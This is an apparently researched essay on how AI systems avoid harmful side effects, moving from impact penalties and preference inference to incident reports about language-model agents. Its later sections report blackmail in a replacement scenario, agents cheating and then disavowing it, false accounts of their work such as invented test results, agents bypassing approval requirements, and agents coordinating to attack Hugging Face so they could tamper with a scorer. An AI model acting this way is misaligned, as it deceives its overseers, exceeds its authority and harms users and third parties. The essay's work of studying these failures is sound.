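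Attainable utility preservation charges little for changes that are easy to undo, and Turner and colleagues prove a bound that explains why. If an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most *k* steps each way, then for any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step, the values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

In SafeLife, the discount factor γ was 0.97, so a goal's value was at most about 33. A change the agent could undo in one step shifted that value by at most 1, and a change it could undo in ten steps shifted it by at most about 9.

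The penalty clearly lowered reward in only one of the four tasks, the version with more green cells. There, the penalized agent earned less than both agents without a penalty and needed about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO. The gains in other tasks are puzzling, because a penalty cannot raise the reward of an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn.

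In a separate trial of different settings on the easy task, the standard setting earned 98 per cent of PPO's reward with just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28 per cent in the main comparison. The results depended noticeably on which randomly generated levels the agents trained on, and most agents were tested on those same levels. When every episode took place on a new level, side effects increased but stayed below PPO's. At high penalty strengths, the agent stopped moving.

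Turner and colleagues do not know why one auxiliary goal was enough, or why four or eight did worse. They suggest that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. Results from the agent whose auxiliary goal was a random combination of pixels partly support this. It caused nearly 50% fewer side effects than PPO in the task with randomly appearing cells, but only slightly fewer in the other tasks. So the structure the autoencoder found in pictures of SafeLife seems to have mattered, and it is hard to predict how well a goal made this way would prevent damage in another environment.

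### Later work and language-model agents

Few researchers have extended these measures to language-model agents, which use tools to edit files, send messages and run commands. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, note that work on side effects in such agents has mostly concerned evaluating the agents rather than changing their incentives.

Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that impact measures have been hard to apply to advanced agents because existing measures suit relatively simple environments, such as grid worlds, and require someone to observe the state of the world. An agent that sends an email cannot see what the recipient does with it or list the states the email has made unreachable. Osogami found little research on impact measures for partly hidden environments. He proposes regulating agents by how many actions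 they take without human involvement, because actions are easier to observe than their results.

In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues did not test the method where part of the state is hidden, apart from the agent's limited view of the grid. They also warned that some environments have no action for doing nothing, that distant effects may not show up in the agent's auxiliary values, and that training separate networks for those values can take a lot of compute.

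Some later methods still compare an action with doing nothing, but they compare different things. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the values of states in imagined situations and penalises an action only if it lowers those values.

Overman and Bayati developed a method based directly on attainable utility preservation that adjusts λ as the agent works, and they tried it on language models. They identify three limits in the original: it requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm will occur. To remove the first limit, they replace the auxiliary values with scores from overseers, but they still add up the absolute differences from the baseline action.

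The text adventures came from MACHIAVELLI, a collection with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored every possible action on one of five criteria (harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust). The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations.

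In ten 100-step runs of one game, the unrestrained player had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate was 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5, a difference in reward well within the noise. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the reward fell to 39.5. A player that always chose the action with the fewest violations earned 35. The rates counted only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond the minimum available at that step, and the counts came from the same model that was playing.

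This is good evidence that a penalty of this form can restrain a language model with moderate downsides. It is weaker evidence for measuring impact, because the overseers judge whether an action is ethical, not how much it changes what anyone could still do. The penalty also still uses the absolute difference, so an action that an overseer rates three points better than the baseline gets the same penalty as one rated three points worse.

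Kovalenko and Redchych have each tool declare its effects instead of measuring them. A tool can be pure, meaning it only calculates something, or it can read, write or destroy. The agent must ask the user before any destructive action, which includes anything that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Small models trained on such tools learned to ask, but they asked much less often with unfamiliar tools because they had associated asking with the names of the tools in training.

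These labels make the same distinction as unreachability and have the same weakness. Deleting a draft and deleting an archive are both labeled destructive, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller loss. But the labels don't require a model of the world, so they are much easier to use where most of the state is hidden.

### When a small impact does great harm

Lindner and colleagues use their chemical plant example to show that the size of an impact does not measure its harm. The AI system running the plant is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reactions each make 10 units of the product, but one releases 5 tonnes of oxygen and the other 2 tonnes of poison. If the penalty is λ per tonne, the oxygen reaction scores 10 − 5λ and the poisonous one 10 − 2λ, so the penalty favors the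 poisonous reaction.

The poisonous reaction scores higher at every λ above 0 until λ reaches 5, when the plant shuts down, so no penalty strength makes the system choose the oxygen. Without a penalty, the system would have been indifferent between the two, so in this case the penalty makes the outcome worse.

Mass is an unusually crude measure of impact, and measures based on options would do better. Poison in a river stops people from fishing, swimming and drinking the water, while extra oxygen in the air prevents almost nothing. Measures based on options work as well as they do because harm is often a loss of options.

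But some harms leave the agent's options unchanged. A robot that reads its owner's diary can still reach every state that mattered to it before. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. If a robot puts the only key to a room in its own drawer, it can still enter the room and can return the key at any time. Relative reachability with γ = 1 therefore gives an impact of 0, even though the person locked out has lost a great deal.

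Beneficial side effects, such as locking away carbon dioxide at no cost, are also a problem. A measure that counts gains would discourage them if they made an auxiliary goal easier to achieve, while a measure that counts only losses would give the system no incentive to produce them.

Lindner and colleagues consider the reply that auxiliary goals do not have to be random. The plant's designer could include the goal of keeping fish alive in the river. The poison would make that goal harder to achieve and the oxygen would not, so the system would choose the oxygen. A goal of providing fresh water to people downstream would protect their interests as well as the robot's options. The overseers in the text adventures work similarly, since people chose honesty and fairness as things to score.

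Lindner and colleagues object that this brings back the original problem. To separate good changes from bad ones, the auxiliary goals would have to reflect what people value in every state the system might reach, and a designer can get these goals wrong as easily as the reward function. For example, if the only auxiliary goal concerned fish, the system could pump the poison into the ground.

The difficulty returns in a milder form, because one goal can cover many kinds of damage that nobody listed. Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using all three as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. Because of the widget goal, the robot would be penalized for damaging the machines, cutting off their power or losing their parts. The designer of the plant would not have to think of groundwater if one of the auxiliary goals was to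 supply a town from its wells.

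## Learning which effects people mind

A robot can detect that it has scratched a wall without recognising that anyone minds. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish between observing an effect and recognising it as unwanted, and impact penalties only require the robot to observe the effect. Other methods try to infer what people mind from how they have arranged a room, how they answer questions or correct a robot, and what they will want to do next.

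### What a tidy room reveals

Shah and colleagues turn their observation about the vase room, that the vases are whole because Alice has been walking round them, into an algorithm. The robot sees the room in state *s*₀ and assumes that Alice has been acting there for *T* steps. It also assumes that she is fairly sensible, so that her chance of taking action *a* in state *s* is

P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*))

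where *Q* is the total reward she can expect after that action. She then chooses almost at random when little is at stake and almost always chooses well when a lot is. For any set of weights θ that Alice might have, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in *s*₀. It picks the weights that make the room it sees most likely, allowing for its prior expectations, and combines them with the specified reward.

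Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who did not care about the vase would break it on half of all trips across the room. The chance of the vase surviving ten trips would then be 1 in 1,024. If Alice cares about the vase, it will almost certainly survive, so finding it intact is strong evidence that she cares. The carpet gives very little evidence about whether she likes walking on it, because the room would look the same either way.

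Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small grid worlds. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train on the path | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick, but no instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
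| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | Yes | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions only the door | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The penalty on changed features made the robot break the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the robot with inferred preferences saw two apples in a basket, concluded that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In the battery tests, it saw that one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so it put in the remaining battery when the train needed it, which the penalties treated as a side effect to avoid. But it also wrongly concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because it could barely tell from the room whether she disliked batteries or liked moving trains.

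The method failed in the last test because Alice had never had a reason to go near the vase. Its survival was therefore not evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid it. The better result therefore depended on the robot giving weight to histories that had not happened.

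The robot's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice's history to be. If it thinks she has been there for 100 steps, two apples in the basket suggest that she hardly wants apples. But the longer a vase has stayed intact, the stronger the evidence that she wants it unbroken. Overestimating *T* therefore distorts inferences about what to do more than inferences about what to leave alone.

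People value some things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there despite human activity, so the method would not infer that anyone wants it. A room also reflects the preferences of whoever could arrange it, and other people may use it too.

The original algorithm needs a list of features and a correct model of how the world works, and it has to consider every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces these with learned models that work backwards from the present state. Given a single state, the new algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator. This extends the idea well beyond grid worlds, but reproducing a skill tests whether the algorithm can infer a task, not whether it can avoid damage.

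### Asking what may be changed

A robot that infers people's preferences from the state of a room will usually conclude that they want the room left as it is, but a request usually requires a change. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask Alice when the inferred preferences conflict with her request. It would have to choose its questions, because being asked about everything would be too annoying.

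*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the world into free (the agent may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box.

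The robot plans repeatedly to find out which features to ask about. It first plans as if it were free to change every unknown feature, and its best plan crosses the carpet. It then plans as if the carpet were locked, and its best plan moves a box and opens a door. It keeps planning with different combinations of the features found so far locked, until no new features turn up. The building has another box and another door, but none of these plans involves them, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

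If the user will answer only one query about *k* features, the robot chooses the query with the smallest maximum regret:

MR(*q*) = max over *q*′ and *c* of [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)]

Here *c* is the set of features that really are free, and *u*(*q*, *c*) is the value of the robot's best safe plan after it has asked *q*. Suppose one route crosses a carpet and takes 2 minutes, another goes through a door and takes 3, and a third changes nothing and takes 12. The robot can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free, so the robot takes the 12-minute route when the 3-minute one was allowed, which wastes 9 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free, which wastes 10 minutes, so it should ask about the carpet.

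Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them much faster than the search did when *k* was larger. A simpler method that built its query greedily did about as well when *k* was small. The tested method's advantage over the greedy one was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

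An agent that starts with a safe plan stays safe while it looks for a better one. An agent without a safe plan has to keep asking which effects people mind, and a safe plan may not exist. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent look for a safe plan, or a proof that none exists, with as few questions as possible. If none exists, the agent stops work.

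The guarantee covers only features in the robot's description of the world. A robot with no concept of a cat, for example, cannot ask whether it may leave the door open. Klassen and colleagues describe a 2012 approach that partly avoids this problem. The system generates several plans and the user picks one. A user who knows about the cat can then reject the plan that leaves the door open, even though the system cannot represent the reason. However, checking whole plans takes the user more effort than answering a question about a carpet.

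### A second objective with a limit on lost time

Locking every unknown feature puts safety before the task. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) put the task first when the harm is unwelcome but not serious. In their example, a robot dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room. They expect the owner might prefer some dirt if keeping off the rug took ten times as long.

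The robot learns a separate penalty for side effects from feedback and leaves its original objective as it was. It then looks for the plan with the lowest penalty among those that do the task almost as well as the best plan, within a permitted loss called the slack. If the fastest route takes 20 steps and the fastest one that keeps the rug clean takes 23, a slack of 3 is enough to allow the clean route. When no clean route exists, the user has to set the slack, and the experiments used 15 per cent of the expected cost of the task.

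Keeping the objectives separate removes the need for a penalty strength λ to convert dirt into minutes. But the robot will then accept any delay within the slack for any reduction in the penalty, however small. With a slack of 3, it would accept a 3-step delay to avoid one speck of dirt.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in a box-pushing task and a driving task, where the side effect was splashing through puddles. Corrections, in which a person steps in, needed the fewest samples, but someone has to watch the agent the whole time. Strict approval, in which a person rejects every action with a side effect, greatly reduced the harm after 500 randomly chosen questions. It worked less well when some harm was unavoidable, because the agent could not tell a small harm from a large one. Lenient approval taught the agent nothing about mild effects. Demonstrations were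 less reliable, since the agent learned nothing about situations the demonstrator had not encountered and treated every difference between its plan and the demonstration as a sign of harm.

All these methods did worse when the researchers removed the relevant features from the agent's view. An agent that could not tell rug from bare floor received contradictory feedback, because pushing the box was acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. The agent could not represent what the person objected to, so more feedback would not have helped.

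### What other people can still do

A robot that puts the only key to a room in its own drawer loses none of its own options. The loss shows up if the measure includes the options of the person locked out. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward an agent partly for how well others can do after it has finished. When the agent reaches a final state *s*′, its reward is

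α₁ · *r*₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(*V*) · *V*(*s*′)

where *r*₁ is its own reward. Each *V* is a guess about what someone may want, giving the value that person could expect starting from *s*′, and P(*V*) is the probability of that guess. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weight of the agent's own interests and of other people's. The guesses can concern one person, many people or nobody in particular.

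In another version, the others act at the same time as the agent, which receives a share of their rewards at every step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this version in a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents enter by the same door, and each has to make a box and leave. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the key to a factory, and there is only one key. An agent loses 1 unit of reward for each step, and another 100 if it cannot make its box. The first agent learns how to behave, with α₁ set at 1, while the second follows a fixed routine.

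| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest settings of α₂, the first agent leaves with the key. Once α₂ is above 1/90, it returns the key on its way out, because this costs it 1 unit and saves the second agent 90. Once α₂ is above 1, it lets the second agent use the key first, which costs the first agent 8 units and saves the second 8, so the total does not improve.

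Very little consideration is therefore enough here, and any setting in a wide range gives a good result. But the first agent was given the second agent's true reward, so the experiment shows only how an agent acts once it knows what others want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not tried to solve the problem of how an agent could learn this. They also warn that different people's rewards may be on different scales, and that a designer could set a coefficient to make the agent harm someone on purpose.

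Too much concern for one person can hurt another. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can reach the exit quickly by crossing a garden, which causes the garden's owner a loss of 20. If the agent weights the owner's loss by a coefficient of 1, it walks around the garden. If the coefficient is 10, it builds a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too. The agent loses 50 by building the fence but prevents a weighted loss of 200.

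The formula also rewards the agent for helping people who did not ask for help. One variant removes this incentive by giving no credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start. Another counts only the worst case. When the agent had to leave a doll somewhere for others to play with, it put the doll near most of them under the basic formula. Under the worst-case variant, it put the doll where the furthest of them had the shortest walk. Under the variant without credit for improvement, it left the doll where it was, since any move would have made things worse for somebody. An agent may also avoid finishing its task if it expects to lose reward for the state it leaves behind. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this does not happen if every step has a negative reward, the agent does not discount future rewards and it always has a way to finish.

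People can only use options they know about. If a robot moves a key from its usual hook to a nearer one, the owner can get it in fewer steps but will look in the wrong place first. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith study epistemic side effects, which are changes in what others know or believe, and propose a way for reinforcement learners to avoid some of them. To do this, the agent has to estimate how well the owner will do while acting on a false belief, not how well someone who knew everything could do. Giving someone a true belief can also do harm, as when a robot mentions a surprise party to the guest of honour.

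### Defining harm by comparison

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action:

harm = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))]

*U* is utility, and the average covers the ways things could have gone under the default, given what did happen. Gains count as zero, so benefits to some patients do not cancel harm to others. An agent can maximise its expected utility minus λ times the expected harm.

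In an example close to one of theirs, half of all untreated patients survive a disease. Drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Drug B cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both drugs have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so an agent that considers only survival has no preference between them. But if the default is no treatment, drug A harms nobody, while drug B harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it.

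The result depends on the default. Suppose the hospital has always used drug B, and a patient's chance of dying on B doesn't depend on whether they would die on A. Of the 20 per cent of patients who would die on drug A, four in five would survive on B. Drug A now harms 16 per cent of patients and drug B harms none, so an agent that avoids harm would switch to drug B, which it previously rejected.

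*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default level of utility. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative action could have led to a better one. The definition relies on a theory of causation in which an action can be a cause even if the result would have happened anyway. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a fatal overdose while a colleague stands ready to give the same one. The patient would have died whatever the first nurse did, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the nurse's action shows no harm. Under this definition, the first nurse did harm the patient.

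This definition needs a judgment about what is normal. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug that gives a patient one year to live, when the illness usually leaves two months and another drug would have given five years. The doctor has done no harm if the default is two months, but has harmed the patient if five years is the normal result of good care. Richens and colleagues' definition leads to the same two conclusions, depending on whether the default action is no drug or the better drug.

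In medicine, professional standards often determine what the patient could expect. Designers of household robots have much less guidance, though leaving other people's belongings intact is an obvious starting point. Both definitions make the default explicit, so people can at least argue about it, but neither supplies it.

### Caution and asking for help

An agent can also treat its reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the situations the designer had in mind. If *w* is the true reward and *w̃* the specified one, the chance that the designer would have chosen *w̃* is

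P(*w̃* | *w*) ∝ exp(β · true value of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in those situations)

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing. The agent works backwards from this to the true rewards that are plausible.

In the standard example, the designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt without thinking of lava. The test environment has no lava, so the reward would work equally well there whether lava was harmless or disastrous. An agent that plans for the worst plausible reward avoids the lava, because it treats the omission as uncertainty about what the designer wants instead of as indifference.

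This works if the thing the designer omitted was absent during testing. If vases stood in the robot's way during every test and the designer didn't notice them breaking, the robot would conclude that broken vases do not matter. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method does not scale to large, complex settings.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) proposed an agent that is pessimistic about how the world works as well. It considers a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst of them. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. Given an assumption about the agent's models, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent has only a small chance of causing an event of a kind that has never happened before. Its performance eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less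 often. The agent is too idealised to run on a computer, and the guarantee covers only new kinds of event, so an agent whose mentor regularly breaks vases may break them too.

A cautious agent holds back or asks a lot of questions. Suppose a short cut saves 1 minute but has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm equivalent to 100 minutes. Taking it without asking has an expected value of −4 minutes, and avoiding it has a value of 0. Asking first is worth 0.95 minutes minus the time the question takes, because the agent then takes the short cut only if it is harmless. The agent should therefore ask if the question takes 10 seconds of the user's time, but skip the short cut if it takes a full minute. If the chance of harm is only 1 in 1,000, asking gains less than 0.1 minutes, so the agent should usually go ahead without asking.

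*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a lawyer who tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for comments. The assistant sends it beyond the in-house team, which breaches confidentiality. Asking the lawyer about every recipient would have prevented this, but the assistant would then have saved the lawyer little or no work. The paper recommends that assistants check in before high-stakes decisions. An assistant can follow this advice only if it recognises that the stakes are high, and the one in the example did not.

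### What language models know and what they do

People untrained in specifying goals may expect a system to fill gaps in their instructions as another person would, for instance by not injuring anyone. Klassen and colleagues suggested in 2022 that planners could draw on general-purpose knowledge bases of typical human preferences and social norms. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, now come close to being such a knowledge base. A model can list what an owner might mind a robot doing in a room full of vases, and a planner could use the list to decide what to ask the owner about.

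This should remove many of the omissions that come from forgetting something obvious. It helps less with facts about particular people. A model may predict that most people want their vases whole but fail to predict that Alice hopes someone will break this one, or that the lawyer's brief is for colleagues only. By the theorem on omitted attributes, even if a model supplied 99 of 100 missing values, a strong enough optimiser could still sacrifice the last one.

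A model can also recognise that people mind an effect and still cause it. In Overman and Bayati's text adventures, the same model played the game and labelled the violations. Without restraints, it made moves that it classed as unethical when asked to judge them. This result is less alarming because the game was fiction and rewarded some of the moves.

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a similar gap in programming and research tasks. Some models cheated to get higher scores, yet disavowed the same strategies when asked about them. In the same year, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested models that managed email at an invented company, where messages revealed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and some models described what they were about to do as unethical in their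 written reasoning. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Other tests had better results. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which accounts for some of the improvement. The weaker overseers in Overman and Bayati's games also reduced the player's violations, so one model's assessment of what people mind can restrain another model if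 the system is designed to use the overseer's scores when choosing actions.

Training can also teach a model to show restraint based on the wrong cue. For example, Kovalenko and Redchych's small models relied on tool names when deciding whether to ask.

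## Side effects of language-model agents in use

An agent with access to someone's computer can delete a folder if it misunderstands a request, whereas a chatbot would usually just give a bad answer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destruction. GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, supplied 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. More than half involved Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

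Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated a working attack and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. In the 207 reports of harm or working attacks, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44 per cent, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17 per cent.

In 42 per cent of reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the user had started the agent. It affected system files in 15 per cent, the user's other files in 14 per cent and secrets in 13 per cent. Agents often have good reason to work outside the project folder, because programs keep their settings elsewhere. But while installing an add-on, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with all the access keys it contained.

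In 68 per cent of the cases where a report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. It acknowledged the damage in 21 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent, for instance by inventing test results.

Zhong and colleagues traced 130 of the 290 reports to a model taking the wrong action. The model pursued the wrong goal in 76 of these, did more than the user had asked in 50, and misused a tool in 27, with some reports counted more than once. These categories don't always explain why the agent acted as it did. An instruction may have left something out, the agent may have misunderstood how a system worked, or it may have gone beyond its permission to reach its goal.

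### Values missing from the instruction

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases. In the first, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In the second, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In the third, an Asian student asked an image generator to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes.

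The users had left out something they probably thought too obvious to mention, much as Alice forgot the vases. A technical mistake may also explain the deleted photographs, since the user could not see which files the agent was removing.

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public collections into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. The most common, with 261 incidents, was a system doing more or reaching further than the user thought they had delegated. In 170 of these, the user was directing the work or taking part at every step. This involvement did not prevent the failure, but it often limited the damage. Unlike the journalist, who had already paid for the eggs, the student could discard the portrait.

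### Mistakes about how a system fits together

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messages, memory and tools. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer and an email account.

One of the researchers, Natalie, asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash's owner was another researcher, Chris. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved this twice.

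The reset wiped the email setup on the agent Ash's computer, so Ash lost access to its mail and its owner, Chris, had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but Chris could still see the email on the mail provider's website, which the reset had not affected.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, because Ash failed to work out what else would change when it removed the email setup. They point out that it could have asked Natalie to change her password instead. But Ash called the reset "nuclear", which suggests it had some idea how drastic the step was, so ignorance may not be the whole explanation.

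Smaller mistakes of this kind can do more damage. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The tilde also stands for the user's home directory, which holds most of a person's files, and the agent deleted that instead. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also wiped home directories in "a handful" of cases while trying to change a setting for a temporary folder, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

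Better knowledge would have prevented these accidents, so they were contingent. But an agent may be able to find out what an unfamiliar operation does only by trying it, so it may learn about a harm by causing it, like the robot that puts a wet mop into a socket. This happened in another case from Wang and colleagues, where an agent testing what it could do with a booking service removed a stranger from a waiting list. When someone asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place.

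### Going beyond the authorised scope

Other agents cross a limit because doing so helps with the task. To fix a bug, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon normally required two people to approve such a change, but Kiro went ahead without that approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. After a software project rejected another agent's contribution, the agent published a post accusing the project's volunteer maintainer of discrimination.

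In a passage quoted by nocode.tech, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's tests and risks, attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". An incomplete reward function likewise allows, in effect, any action it doesn't penalise.

In a much larger case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident over six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

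According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents were trying to get passing scores on their exercises. Many had found a way to cheat but expected the automatic scorer to reject their answers. The most common reason they gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other reasons were to get solutions to particular exercises, or access to shared infrastructure and credentials. Hundreds of agents obtained data from Hugging Face within hours.

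By Ward and colleagues' test, the agents intended to learn how the scorer worked, because they would have had little reason to attack if they had already known. The harm to Hugging Face did not improve their scores, so by the same test they did not intend it.

The incident shows how far agents can go for a goal as trivial as a test score. It is weaker evidence about agents that do office work, since these agents had been told to break into software and their main error was attacking the wrong target. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The investigators examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not how far the intrusion went or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its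 own findings on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring.

### Tests across model generations

Some developers now test for destructive actions before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to try to destroy data when they found changes the user had made while the model was working. It therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

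This training is a good way to fix one known omission in the reward. OpenAI ran the test again on GPT-5.5, and its card for GPT-5.6 also covers accidental data destruction. Even so, GPT-5.6 wiped home directories after its release. A model trained to respect other people's edits can still make a mistake about a folder setting.

Comparisons between model generations are also imprecise. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its figures for earlier models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from those in previous cards.

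For GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6 Sol, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or deleting data. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, compares the size of the improvement in different tests:

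| Test | Change from Sol to Astra |
|---|---|
| Version of ExploitGym designed to tempt the model to misbehave | From 55.4% to 0% |
| Following bad instructions from other agents on a message board | From 52% to 0% |
| Realistic work environments | Two to three times less often |
| Simulated coding work, behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to | About half as often |
| Simulated coding work, less serious misbehaviour | Almost no change |

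The improvement was greatest in the tests that most resembled the Hugging Face incident. The post argues that OpenAI trained away the behaviour exposed by that incident without fixing the underlying problem, and that the pattern is hard to explain in any other way, but this seems too strong. Models may recognise a test more easily when the temptation is obvious than when it looks like an ordinary task, which would also produce a bigger improvement there. If serious misbehaviour really fell by half in ordinary coding work, the training also had some effect beyond the cases it was modelled on. Still, a score of 0 per cent on a test resembling that incident is weak evidence that the next accident will be avoided.

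*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* also cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In simulated environments, Astra carried out a range of malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) against open-source providers. The results suggest that Astra's restraint in OpenAI's own tests does not carry over to every setting.

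A model's average behaviour can improve while its worst behaviour becomes more dangerous. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* suggests that this applies to an Anthropic model because people rely more heavily on a capable model and let it do more on its own. If harmful actions became half as common but each did three times as much damage, total damage would rise by half.

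### The missing count of harmless runs

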